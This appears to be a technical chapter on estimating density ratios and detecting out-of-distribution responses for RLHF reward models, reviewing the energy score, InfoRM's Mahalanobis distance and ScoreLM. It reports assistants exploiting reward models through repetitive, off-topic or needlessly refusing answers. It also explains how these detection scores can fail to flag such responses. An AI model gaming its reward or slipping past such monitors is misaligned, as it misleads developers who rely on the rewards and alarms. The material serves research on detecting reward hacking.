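Two-sample tests use the same data to check whether both samples could have come from one distribution. In the classifier version, the analyst trains a classifier on half of each sample to tell labelled cases from deployment cases, then measures its accuracy on the other half. Because the samples differ in size, the analyst uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on labelled cases and the accuracy on deployment cases. It is 50% on average if the distributions are the same. To judge whether a higher value could be due to chance, the analyst repeatedly shuffles which held-out cases are marked as labelled or deployment and counts how often the balanced accuracy is at least as high.

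The kernel version needs no training. A kernel $k$ scores the similarity of two cases, for instance near 1 if their embeddings are close and near 0 if they are far apart. The squared maximum mean discrepancy compares similarity within the samples to similarity across them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)],$$

where $z,z'$ are labelled cases and $u,u'$ are deployment cases. Shuffling the origin marks again shows how large a value chance would produce.

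A rejection from either test means that the distributions differ somewhere. It does not say whether deployment has left the support, and the classifier's accuracy does not settle that question either. The best balanced accuracy that any classifier can reach is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same region. In variant B that region is contract review, with 0% of the labels and 2% of deployment. The ideal classifier marks contracts as deployment and everything else as labelled. It is right on all labelled cases and on 2% of deployment cases, so its balanced accuracy is 51%, although the 2% has no labels at all. If coding questions instead rise from 10% of cases to 40%, the ideal classifier reaches 65%, although 2,000 labels cover coding.

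A real classifier may not even reach 51%. If it picks out contracts but splits the ordinary cases at random, its balanced accuracy is 50.5%. With half of the running example held out (10,000 labelled and 1,000 deployment cases), chance alone moves that figure by about 0.8 points in either direction. But on the same held-out data, a classifier that flags only contracts would flag about 20 deployment cases and no labelled ones, a result that shuffled marks would practically never reproduce. The test result therefore depends on whether the classifier happened to isolate the new task.

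The kernel test has a similar weakness. Since deployment in variant B is 98% ordinary cases and 2% contracts, the squared discrepancy between the two samples is $0.02^2=0.0004$ times the squared discrepancy between contracts and ordinary cases. With 2,000 deployment cases, chance alone can produce a squared discrepancy about that large. Both tests also tend to lose power as the number of features grows.

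### Effective sample size

Analysts can use the estimated ratios to weight the labels, for example to estimate the reward model's accuracy in deployment from comparisons held out of its training. Enabe and Provasi split the error of such an estimate into error from wrong ratios and sampling noise. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the error from wrong ratios is at most the average absolute error of the ratios over labelled cases, so an average error of 0.05 can move the estimated accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Sampling noise grows when a few cases have most of the total weight.

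Effective sample size measures the second part. It is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give an average with the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In variant A, 19,980 labels each have a weight of 0.981 and the 20 contract labels each have a weight of 20. The weights add up to 20,000 and their squares to about 27,200, so the effective sample size is about 14,700. That is large enough to estimate the overall average, but the estimate for contract review still depends on 20 labels, and an accuracy of 50% measured on 20 pairs has a standard error of 11 points.

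Variant B looks even better because every label has the same weight, 0.98, so the effective sample size is the full 20,000. But the formula uses only the labelled cases, which include none of the cases without support.

| | Labels on the growing task | Largest density ratio | Best possible balanced accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding rises from 10% to 40% | 2,000 | 4 | 65% | 10,000 |
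| Variant A | 20 | 20 | 51% | 14,700 |
| Variant B | 0 | none | 51% | 20,000 |

The last column makes the shift with the most labels on the growing task look the worst and the shift with none look the best. Only the largest ratio, among the summary figures in the table, puts the three shifts in the right order, but for variant B an estimator will return a finite number instead of the true infinite value.

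A low effective sample size is still informative, because it means that the estimate depends on a small part of the labels. Effective sample size falls quickly over the turns of a conversation. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that if the ratios at successive steps are independent and identically distributed, the average squared ratio of the whole sequence is the one-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. In variant A the average squared ratio is 1.36. Under that assumption, ten turns with this value would give an average squared ratio of about 21.8 for the whole conversation, and 20,000 labelled conversations would have an effective sample size of about 920.

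### Why estimates fail when the samples are far apart

Classifier estimates also fail when the two distributions overlap but lie far apart. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) named this failure the density chasm. When the samples are easy to separate, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while its ratio estimates are wrong by many orders of magnitude.

With samples of equal size, a deployment case whose estimated log ratio is $g$ adds $\log(1+e^{-g})$ to the classifier's loss. Suppose the true log ratio in some region is 20 (a ratio of about 485 million). An estimate of 10 (a ratio of about 22,000) adds 0.00005 per case, while the correct value adds 0.000000002. Only labelled cases in that region could push the estimate towards the right value, and one would turn up about once for every 485 million deployment cases there, so the classifier has no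 data to distinguish a ratio of 22,000 from one of 485 million.

Rhodes and colleagues isolated this cause in a problem with a single feature. They took two normal distributions with the same centre and standard deviations of 0.000001 and 1. They gave the classifier the correct functional form with one free parameter, which ruled out the model and the optimiser as sources of error. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the fitted parameter was still far from the true one. Over the range of sample sizes they tried, each multiplication of the sample size by the same factor reduced the error by only a constant amount. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) cites a corresponding formal result that the number of samples needed to bound a KL divergence with confidence grows exponentially with the divergence.

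As a rule of thumb, Rhodes and colleagues put the limit of single-classifier estimates at a divergence of about 20 nats. The limit is rough, since their one-feature example has a divergence of only about 13 nats. An assistant's responses can easily reach such divergences if analysts compare raw text. At the 5% rise per token in the earlier example, a response of about 410 tokens is 20 nats from the starting policy. A feature map that merges cases can only reduce the divergence, which makes the ratio easier to estimate but can also hide the new task.

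### Telescoping through intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' solution replaces one easy classification problem with several hard ones. They write the two distributions as $p_0$ and $p_m$, put intermediate distributions between them, and use the identity

$$\frac{p_0(z)}{p_m(z)}=\frac{p_0(z)}{p_1(z)}\cdot\frac{p_1(z)}{p_2(z)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(z)}{p_m(z)}.$$

Each factor compares two neighbours that are close enough for a classifier to confuse, so its estimate is reliable. The intermediate distributions, which Rhodes and colleagues call waymarks, exist only as samples. For continuous features, the method draws a random case from each end and mixes the two:

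$$z_k=\sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;z_0+\alpha_k\,z_m,$$

with $\alpha_k$ rising from 0 to 1. For discrete features, it takes the first $k$ of $m$ blocks of coordinates from one case and the rest from the other. One neural network then learns all the factors together. They share most of its layers, each has its own output layer, and training minimises the average of their logistic losses.

In the one-feature problem, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than the single classifier with 100,000. Most of the other experiments estimate mutual information, the average log ratio between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if independent. Rhodes and colleagues chose problems where they could calculate the true value. On correlated normal variables, the single classifier became badly inaccurate when the true value exceeded 20 nats, while telescoping stayed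 accurate up to about 80 nats with 320 variables. On pairs of grids of handwritten characters, only telescoping recovered the true value of about 35 nats. The characters could be identified from its learned features with more than 97% accuracy at every grid size, while competing methods lost 20 to 60 percentage points as the grids grew from 4 to 9 characters.

They also used density ratios to model images of handwritten digits, starting from a reference distribution and scoring the result in bits per pixel, where lower is better. With a plain normal distribution as the reference, which scores 2.01 on its own, the single classifier scored 1.96 to 2.01 and telescoping scored 1.35 to 1.39, depending on how they estimated the score. With a neural reference that already fitted the images well, both methods scored 1.09 to 1.10. Telescoping adds little unless the distributions are far apart.

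It also takes more work, because the analyst has to choose the number and spacing of the waymarks. Rhodes and colleagues did this with a grid search. In one experiment on digits, using between 5 and 30 waymarks changed the score by no more than 0.03, but a worse way of mixing the cases raised it from 1.23 to 1.33.

A more serious problem is that each factor is trained on cases near its own two waymarks, but the product requires evaluating all of them at the same point $z$. Rhodes and colleagues recognised this mismatch and found no harm from it in their experiments. Srivastava and colleagues, a group that includes Rhodes and both co-authors, later demonstrated a failure with normal distributions centred at −1 and 1 and three waymarks between them. Each of the four factors was accurate on its own training distribution, but the factors and their product were inaccurate on samples from the two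 ends. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* repeated the objection in 2026 and added that the cases of interest can also be far from both ends.

Srivastava and colleagues instead train a single classifier to distinguish among the two distributions being compared and auxiliary distributions between or around them. The estimated log ratio of the two compared distributions is the difference between the classifier's scores for them, and in theory it is correct wherever any of the distributions has probability. The auxiliary distributions have to overlap with both of the compared distributions. Srivastava and colleagues report that this method estimates ratios more accurately than telescoping on synthetic and real data.

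Other successors use a continuous path instead of separate waymarks. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) tests such a method on normal distributions with means of 0 and 4 in every coordinate. Their divergence is 8 nats per coordinate, so three coordinates are enough to exceed the 20-nat limit. After the same number of training steps, the new method was more accurate than an earlier continuous-path method, and each step took about 5 milliseconds instead of 15. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the numerical integration along the path with a single, partly analytic step. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) adds random variation to the path so that the intermediate distributions have wider support.

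For reward labels, these methods help when the labelled and deployment data overlap only thinly, but not when the labelled data has no support for some deployment cases. The intermediate cases are artificial mixtures that no labeller has judged. In variant B, a chain of waymarks from contracts to ordinary tasks would give a finite ratio for contracts, because the last factor in the chain would extrapolate to a region where it had hardly any training data. The true ratio there is not finite, so a smoother path would only make the wrong estimate look more credible.

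### Ratios without an upper bound

Much of the theory of ratio estimation assumes that the true ratio stays below a fixed bound, which is the demanding half of strict overlap. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* drops this assumption. Its method starts from the relative density ratio, which compares deployment with a mixture of both distributions, where $0<\alpha<1$:

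$$\phi_\alpha(z)=\frac{q(z)}{(1-\alpha)\,p(z)+\alpha\,q(z)}=\frac{w(z)}{\alpha\,w(z)+1-\alpha}.$$

However large $w$ becomes, $\phi_\alpha$ cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. The method estimates this bounded quantity, cuts off values too close to the limit, and converts back with

$$w(z)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\phi_\alpha(z)}{1-\alpha\,\phi_\alpha(z)}.$$

The conversion magnifies errors near the limit. With $\alpha=0.5$, a relative ratio of 1.90 converts to 19, 1.95 to 39 and 1.99 to 199. Contract review has 20 labels in variant A and none in variant B, yet its relative ratio rises only from 1.905 to 2. The cut-off caps the final estimate at a level that the analyst raises as the samples grow, so the method would return a finite number even in variant B.

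The paper proves that the estimated ratio converges to the true one, and that regression weighted by it converges at close to the best possible rate. These results assume covariate shift and enough overlap for the ratio to exist everywhere in deployment. They also assume that the ratio's $m$-th power has a finite average over labelled cases for some $m$ above 2, and that the relative ratio is smooth in a technical sense. The regression result also requires the number of unlabelled cases to grow as a power of the number of labelled ones.

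The condition on the $m$-th power allows some unbounded ratios and excludes others. If a feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in both samples and its mean moves from 0 to 1, every power of the ratio has a finite average. If the mean stays the same and the deployment variance is at least twice the labelled variance, the average of the squared ratio is infinite.

Even when the theory applies, the ratios may be too uneven to use as weights. In the example with the shifted mean, the average squared ratio is $e\approx 2.72$, so 20,000 labels have an effective size of about 7,400. With ten independent features that each shift by one standard deviation, the average is $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$, and the effective size falls below one. The KL divergence is only 5 nats, well within the range where a classifier can estimate the ratio accurately. The ratios are therefore still useful for finding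 where labels are sparse, even though they can't be used as weights.

### What weak support leaves identifiable

Chen and colleagues separate three kinds of weak support: missing support, thin overlap, where the density ratio has no upper bound, and distributions that concentrate on sets with no shared probability, like the square and its diagonal in the earlier example.

Thin overlap makes estimates less precise. Chen and colleagues report results by Mehrabi and Wager showing that, for long-running decision processes, estimators that truncate large ratios converge at the usual rate if the average squared ratio is finite, and more slowly if it is infinite. When support is missing, more data does not help, but analysts can restrict the question to the covered region or bound the answer. If the reward model in variant B ranks 80% of ordinary pairs correctly, its overall deployment accuracy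 lies between 78.4% and 80.4%, because its accuracy on contracts could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Narrower bounds require an assumption about how the reward behaves beyond the labels.

Chen and colleagues measure the thickness of overlap by $1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, among other quantities. It is 0.98 in variant B and 0.7 for the shift towards coding, so, like balanced accuracy, it does not distinguish missing support from a change in proportions.

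They also argue that one unsupported step makes two processes mutually singular, meaning that the processes share no probability. But their proof shows only that the target process can produce some sequences that the data process cannot, which is a failure of overlap. If 2% of deployment conversations turn to contracts at some point and no labelled conversation does, the other 98% can still overlap with the labelled data.

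### Applications to preference labels

Several published methods apply density ratios to preference data, and the reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues is the closest to reward-model training. It calculates the ratios from the policies' probabilities, which avoids the estimation problems above but requires the starting policy's probability for every response in the reward model's training data. Ackermann and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave preference data from other policies to later work. Many developers have preference data that includes responses from other policies, and they would have to estimate the ratios from samples.

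Shi and colleagues estimate density ratios on human preference data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Their early sample has 2,816 comparisons labelled with human choices, and their middle sample has 3,590 labelled with the choices of a panel of six AI judges. They treat a later sample of 1,499 comparisons as unlabelled deployment data. They aim to predict how well a score learned from the AI judges' choices agrees with human choices in the later period. They measure agreement by AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

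Shi and colleagues estimated an AUC of 0.848, with a 95% interval from 0.814 to 0.881. When they later tested two versions of the trained score on the withheld human choices, the AUCs were 0.810 and 0.812, just below the interval. The estimate without ratio-based correction was about 0.797, which is 0.051 lower than the corrected one and closer to these results. They caution that the estimate is for an ideal score learned from unlimited data, while the later AUCs are for the scores actually trained, so the gap is not a clean measure of error. Even so, this comparison gives little reason to think that the weighting improved the prediction.

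The method assumes bounded density ratios and full support. Before the analysis, the researchers applied a "common-family rule" to the models in the comparisons, which kept 1,499 of 3,027 later comparisons. If the rule dropped models missing from the other periods, as its name suggests, it also dropped the comparisons most likely to lie outside the labels' support.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains the reward model without a deployment sample. It trains against the least favourable distribution within a set distance $\rho$ of the labelled one, by giving more weight to the labelled pairs that are more probable under that distribution. The distance is an average of a function of $dQ/dP$ over the labelled data, and the algorithm can only reweight pairs that it has. This could protect contract review in variant A by giving the 20 pairs more weight,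 but variant B has no such pairs to reweight.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, train a language model using an estimated density ratio between preferred and non-preferred responses. They found that this ratio often diverges during training, so they replaced it with a relative ratio, which has an upper bound. Coverage estimates have the same instability, but their ratio compares two parts of the labelled data, so it carries no information about deployment. Chen and colleagues' survey also lists work on importance weighting for aligning language models under deployment shift.

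## Out-of-distribution scores for single cases

Estimating a density ratio requires a sample of deployment cases, but analysts often want to judge a single case, for example to decide whether to trust the reward for an answer an assistant has just written. An out-of-distribution score is a number for one case that should rise as the case becomes less like the reference data. Computing it requires reference data, or a model trained on them, but no deployment sample.

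Researchers have built out-of-distribution scores for reward models from the rewards themselves, from distances between internal representations, and from the probability of the text under a model of the labelled responses. In experiments, all of these scores separate some unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. But each score also misses some unfamiliar cases, and some of the missed cases are the kinds of responses that reinforcement learning tends to produce.

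### Measuring detection

To evaluate a score, researchers check how well it separates cases they know to be familiar from cases they know to be unfamiliar. They usually summarize the result with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the AUC from the previous section, here the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A useless score has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one 100%.

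AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, including ones nobody would use. Suppose one score gives a fifth of the unfamiliar cases extreme values and gives the rest the same range of values as familiar cases. Its AUROC is $0.2\times 100\%+0.8\times 50\%=60\%$. A second score gives all unfamiliar cases slightly higher values, and its AUROC is also 60%. With the threshold set so that 1% of familiar cases raise an alarm, the first score catches about 21% of unfamiliar cases. The second catches about 2.5%, if its values are normally distributed with equal spread for familiar and unfamiliar cases.

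FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% detection, measures performance at a single threshold. Researchers choose one class as positive, set the threshold so that the score classifies 95% of that class correctly, and report the share of the other class that it misclassifies. Papers differ on which class is positive. If it is the familiar class, FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar cases missed when 5% of familiar cases raise an alarm. If it is the unfamiliar class, FPR@95 is the share of familiar cases that raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. A score no better than chance has an FPR@95 of 95% either way. Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how rare unfamiliar cases are, although that rarity largely determines what share of alarms are correct.

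### The energy score

The energy score comes from classification. A classifier gives each class $c$ a raw score $L_c$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The energy score is

$$S=-\log\sum_c e^{L_c},$$

which is low when at least one logit is high. The reasoning is that training raises $L_c$ for inputs that resemble the training examples of class $c$, so an input that resembles no class should have low logits and a high energy score.

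LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted the score to reward models by treating the two responses as two classes:

$$S(x,y_1,y_2)=-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

The score was chosen because it needs only the reward model's outputs. Users often cannot see the model's hidden states, and they cannot measure distance from the training data when developers do not release it.

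Their main experiment used translation. They took an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and human comparisons between summaries from Summarize From Feedback, which was part of the model's training data. They then used a translation model to translate the prompts, the responses, or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time. The table's figures for translated text are averages over the three languages. Calibration error is the average gap between the reward model's confidence in its choices and the share of choices it gets right.

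| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the prompts lowered it by 2. The energy score also detected translated responses more easily than translated prompts, but it detected both poorly. The main text does not specify which class is positive, so the result has two possible readings. Either about 71% of the cases with translated responses go unnoticed when 5% of English cases raise an alarm, or about 71% of English cases raise an alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the translated ones. Neither would be much use to a developer,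 and a change of language is easy to notice by other means.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words, varying the probability of changing each word. Detection improved as the text became more garbled. The translation results were similar to those at a probability of about 15%, a fairly mild disturbance. They conjecture that pretraining on many languages lets the model represent a French summary much like an English one. They caution that random word changes do not correspond to any real shift, and that the original preference may no longer hold for badly garbled text.

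### Why a high reward looks familiar

The energy score has a flaw that follows from how comparisons train a reward model. The labels leave one constant per prompt undetermined, so the rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+b(x)$ fit any labelled sample equally well. Replacing the first with the second changes the energy score:

$$-\log\big(e^{r(x,y_1)+b(x)}+e^{r(x,y_2)+b(x)}\big)=S(x,y_1,y_2)-b(x).$$

A pair of responses with rewards 1 and 0 has an energy score of −1.31. If the reward model adds 5 to the reward of every response to that prompt, the score falls to −6.31, but the probability of preferring the first response is still 73%. Two reward models that agree on every preference can therefore rank prompts by familiarity in opposite orders. Classifiers have the same ambiguity, because adding a constant to all the logits for an input leaves its class probabilities unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't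 explain why the energy score works when it does work for classifiers, and any success comes from how networks train in practice.

Write $r_{\max}$ for the higher of the two rewards and $\Delta\ge 0$ for the gap between them. Then

$$S=-r_{\max}-\log(1+e^{-\Delta}).$$

The last term lies between 0 and $\log 2\approx 0.69$, so the energy score is within 0.69 of the negative of the higher reward. Cases therefore look familiar when their rewards are high and unfamiliar when they are low, whatever the labels cover. This may explain part of the translation results, because a French summary of an English post is a poor answer to most readers and the reward model may simply have given it a low reward.

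The flaw matters most during reinforcement learning, because training raises the assistant's rewards. If the assistant finds a kind of response that the reward model overrates, the energy scores of those responses fall, and they look more familiar than the labelled ones. An alarm set using the energy scores of ordinary responses would go off less often as the problem grew.

Combining the two rewards differently does not solve this. If a score computed from $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$ stays the same when both rise by the same constant, it can depend only on their difference. If it also ignores the order of the responses, it depends only on $\Delta$, which determines the model's confidence, $\sigma(\Delta)$. LeVine and colleagues found that confidence, used as an out-of-distribution score, detected altered words less well than energy did. Overconfidence may be the reason. When they altered a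 few words in the responses, moving them only slightly outside the training data, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. A better score needs information beyond the two rewards.

### Distance in a compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far a response lies from typical responses inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an extra layer between the final hidden state and the score, called an information bottleneck. This layer represents each case by a vector $s$ of 128 or 256 numbers. An encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, draws the number from the corresponding normal distribution, and passes the result to a small network $g$ that computes the reward. For each labelled pair, training maximises

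$$\log\sigma\big(g(s^+)-g(s^-)\big)-\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(s\mid x,y^+)\,\|\,N(0,I))+\mathrm{KL}(p(s\mid x,y^-)\,\|\,N(0,I))\big],$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ represent the chosen and rejected responses and $N(0,I)$ is the standard normal distribution. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The KL terms grow with the amount of information that $s$ carries about the case, so training tends to remove details that do not help predict preferences.

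The compression appears to help on unfamiliar data. With Llama2-7B as the base model, InfoRM and a standard reward model had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs from Anthropic Helpful, one of their training sets (73.72% and 73.62%). On RewardBench, a benchmark neither had trained on, InfoRM reached 68.7% and the standard model 64.9%.

To score a response, Miao and colleagues first run InfoRM on outputs of the starting policy and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $C$ of the vectors $s$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

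$$d^2=(s-\mu)^{\top}C^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

If the features are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the features' squared distances from their means, with each distance measured in standard deviations. In general it also accounts for correlations, so a response that breaks a usual pattern between two features gets a large distance even if each feature looks normal on its own.

If the reference vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution with $k$ features, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The probability that a reference response would lie at least this far out is then

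$$p=1-F_{\chi^2_k}(d^2),$$

where $F_{\chi^2_k}$ is the cumulative distribution function. Miao and colleagues flag a response if $p<0.01$, and call the share of flagged responses in a batch the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability. In theory it is 1% for the starting policy's own outputs.

With 128 features, $d^2$ averages 128 for reference responses, and the 0.01 threshold is about 168. An otherwise average response has to move about 6.3 standard deviations on one feature to reach the threshold, or about 7.5 with 256 features. The test is much more sensitive to small shifts spread over many features than to one large shift, so it can miss a new task that changes a single feature.

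### What the distance detects

Miao and colleagues tested the distance on four language models and fifteen data sets. They asked GPT-4 to mark responses as "reward-hacked" if they were severely repetitive, refused harmless requests out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In all settings, the marked responses had much larger distances than the trained assistant's other responses, which had distances similar to those of the starting policy. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability was low early in reinforcement learning and rose sharply later, when the assistant began to exploit the reward model. In the one setting where they compared distance measures, Euclidean and cosine distance both separated the marked responses from the others poorly.

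The evidence is mainly plots, which show separation but not a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. GPT-4's labels also identify bad writing rather than missing support. A repetitive answer to a familiar question can be marked as hacked, while a fluent answer to a question unlike any in the reward training labels usually won't be. The results are therefore better evidence about detecting one kind of bad response than about coverage.

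In GPT-4 evaluations on two data sets with Llama2-7B, stopping training when the outlier probability rose gave a better assistant than either standard training or the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A rise in this probability is therefore a useful signal to stop training, even if some flagged responses lie inside the support.

Miao and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. The outlier probability then stays low, but this cannot confirm that the responses are good, because training now suppresses the quantity that the alarm measures. GPT-4's comparisons of the assistants are better evidence. On Anthropic Harmless prompts with Llama2-7B, the assistant trained with the distance penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against one trained with InfoRM alone, tied 44.5% and lost 16.3%.

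The method does not transfer directly to existing reward models. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in the hidden states of a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to the responses GPT-4 marked. They conclude that the outlier probability applies only to InfoRM's representation, so a developer using it must train a new reward model.

### The normal assumption and the false-alarm rate

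The 1% false-alarm rate depends on the reference vectors being normally distributed, and matching the mean and covariance is not enough. Suppose every feature has a variance of 0.75 in half of the starting policy's responses and 1.25 in the other half. The overall variance is 1, as assumed, but with 128 features about 16% of the responses exceed the threshold of 168, almost all of them from the half with the larger variance.

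Miao and colleagues deal with this by removing reference responses that lie far from the rest, so that the remainder is approximately normally distributed. This makes the chi-squared formula fit better, but it can also remove familiar responses. If 5% of the starting policy's answers are refusals that form their own cluster, the filter may discard them. Later refusals would then raise alarms even if labellers had judged thousands of refusals. Miao and colleagues also apply a further mapping to the vectors that makes hacked responses easier to distinguish. That is reasonable for detecting those responses, but it is another reason to measure the false-alarm rate on fresh data.

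The size of the reference sample also matters because analysts estimate $\mu$ and $C$ from it, while the formula treats them as known. If the features are perfectly normal, $d^2$ for a new response exactly follows a scaled F distribution. With 128 features and 1,000 reference responses, about 14% of new responses from the same distribution exceed the 0.01 threshold. With 20,000 reference responses, about 1.2% do.

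Analysts can avoid both problems by scoring reference responses that they did not use to estimate $\mu$ and $C$, and setting the threshold at the distance that 1% of those responses exceed. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### Reference data and the geometry of comparisons

Miao and colleagues take their reference from the starting policy, so their distance has the blind spots of that choice, including contract review in variant B. They justify the choice by noting that developers typically collect preference labels on the starting policy's outputs. In their own experiments, however, they trained the starting policies on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the reward models on Anthropic's published comparisons, which contain responses from other models.

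They also give a theoretical reason for the distance, which applies when the reward is linear in the features, $r=\theta\cdot s$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights learned from the labels, let $d_i$ be the difference in features within labelled pair $i$, and let $M=\sum_i d_id_i^{\top}$. Statistical theory confines the true weights to a region $(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}M(\theta-\hat\theta)\le B$ for some constant $B$. The lowest reward that any weights in this region give to a response is

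$$\hat\theta\cdot s-\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{s^{\top}M^{-1}s}.$$

The second term measures how uncertain the reward is, given the labels, and has the form of a Mahalanobis distance. Miao and colleagues replace $M$ with $C$, the covariance of the starting policy's outputs. They assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws with features averaging zero, which makes $M$ proportional to $C$.

Two responses to the same prompt are not independent, however. In the earlier example, either both responses in a labelled pair cite sources or neither does. Citing sources has an ordinary variance in $C$, so neither kind of response gets a large distance. But $M$ is zero in that direction, so the uncertainty computed from it is unlimited. Analysts who have the labelled pairs can avoid this problem for linear rewards by computing $M$ and applying it to differences between deployment responses.

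The bottleneck adds a further risk because its KL penalty pushes training to discard distinctions that never affected a labelled preference. In variant B, these may include the difference between contract review and summarising, in which case the model would encode contracts close to summaries. The compression that makes hacked responses stand out can therefore also make a new task hard to detect.

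### A language model of the labelled responses

The third approach estimates how probable the text itself is under the labelled data. Dai and colleagues do this with ScoreLM, their reward model that also predicts the next token. It keeps the language model's original output layer for that prediction and has a second one for the reward. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\beta(a_t\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big].$$

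Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of a labelled response and $\beta$ is the predicted probability of that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The first term trains the reward and the second trains $\beta$ to imitate the labelled responses. Dai and colleagues set $\alpha=0.01$ and found that ScoreLM predicted preferences about as well as a standard reward model at three model sizes. Computing the score takes almost no extra time because the same network produces both the reward and $\beta$.

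The implementation sets the cut-off for unsupported tokens, $\beta$, at $10^{-4}$. One token below it is enough to flag a long response. Dai and colleagues reason that errors accumulate after a single unsupported token, because every later token depends on it.

Their training algorithm, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization, uses the rule to keep the assistant away from unsupported text. Reinforcement learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the reward that the assistant can expect if it writes token $a$ after the text $s$. The algorithm changes how it updates this estimate:

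$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } \beta(a\mid s)>0\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding $a$, $a'$ is the assistant's next token, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. The assistant learns to avoid unsupported tokens, and the rewards for supported tokens don't change. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, this method converges to the best assistant that uses only supported tokens.

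### Evidence from a gold reward model

Dai and colleagues needed correct labels for thousands of pairs to check that the rule identifies cases where the reward model fails. They trained a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters on 57,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, used it to relabel 30,000 data points, and trained ScoreLM models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels. The standard for a good answer stays fixed, so covariate shift holds by construction and any loss of accuracy comes from the change in responses.

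The accuracies reported earlier come from the first of three training runs with different random seeds. The other two gave a smaller difference:

| Run | Supported pairs | Unsupported pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 points |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 points |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 points |

The average difference is 14.3 points. It is large in every run, so the rule finds responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. Accuracy on unsupported pairs is still above 50%, so their rewards contain some information.

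The gold model also learned from a finite sample, and it extrapolates on responses unlike those in UltraFeedback, which are the responses of interest. Accuracy on unsupported pairs therefore measures agreement with a larger model that may also be wrong about those pairs.

A further experiment used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the gold model. After 158 training steps, the assistant trained with Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization won 61.5% of comparisons with the starting assistant. The assistant trained with standard reinforcement learning won 46.8%, which is worse than no training. Training on the lowest reward from an ensemble, a method covered in the next section, gave 51.8%. These results support the rule as a training constraint but do not measure how often it is right about a single response.

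### Longer responses raise more alarms

Because one token is enough to flag a response, long responses have more chances to be flagged by mistake. If each token of an ordinary labelled response falls below the cut-off with probability $q$, independently of the others, a response of $T$ tokens raises a false alarm with probability

$$1-(1-q)^T.$$

At a per-token false-alarm rate of $q=0.1\%$, 26% of 300-token responses raise a false alarm. This share is about 5% at 56 tokens, the average length of preferred responses in Anthropic Helpful, and about 32% at 389 tokens, the average in HelpSteer3. Keeping the share at 1% for 300-token responses would require a per-token rate of about 0.003%. Real tokens are not independent, and if rare tokens cluster in a few responses, fewer responses would raise false alarms.

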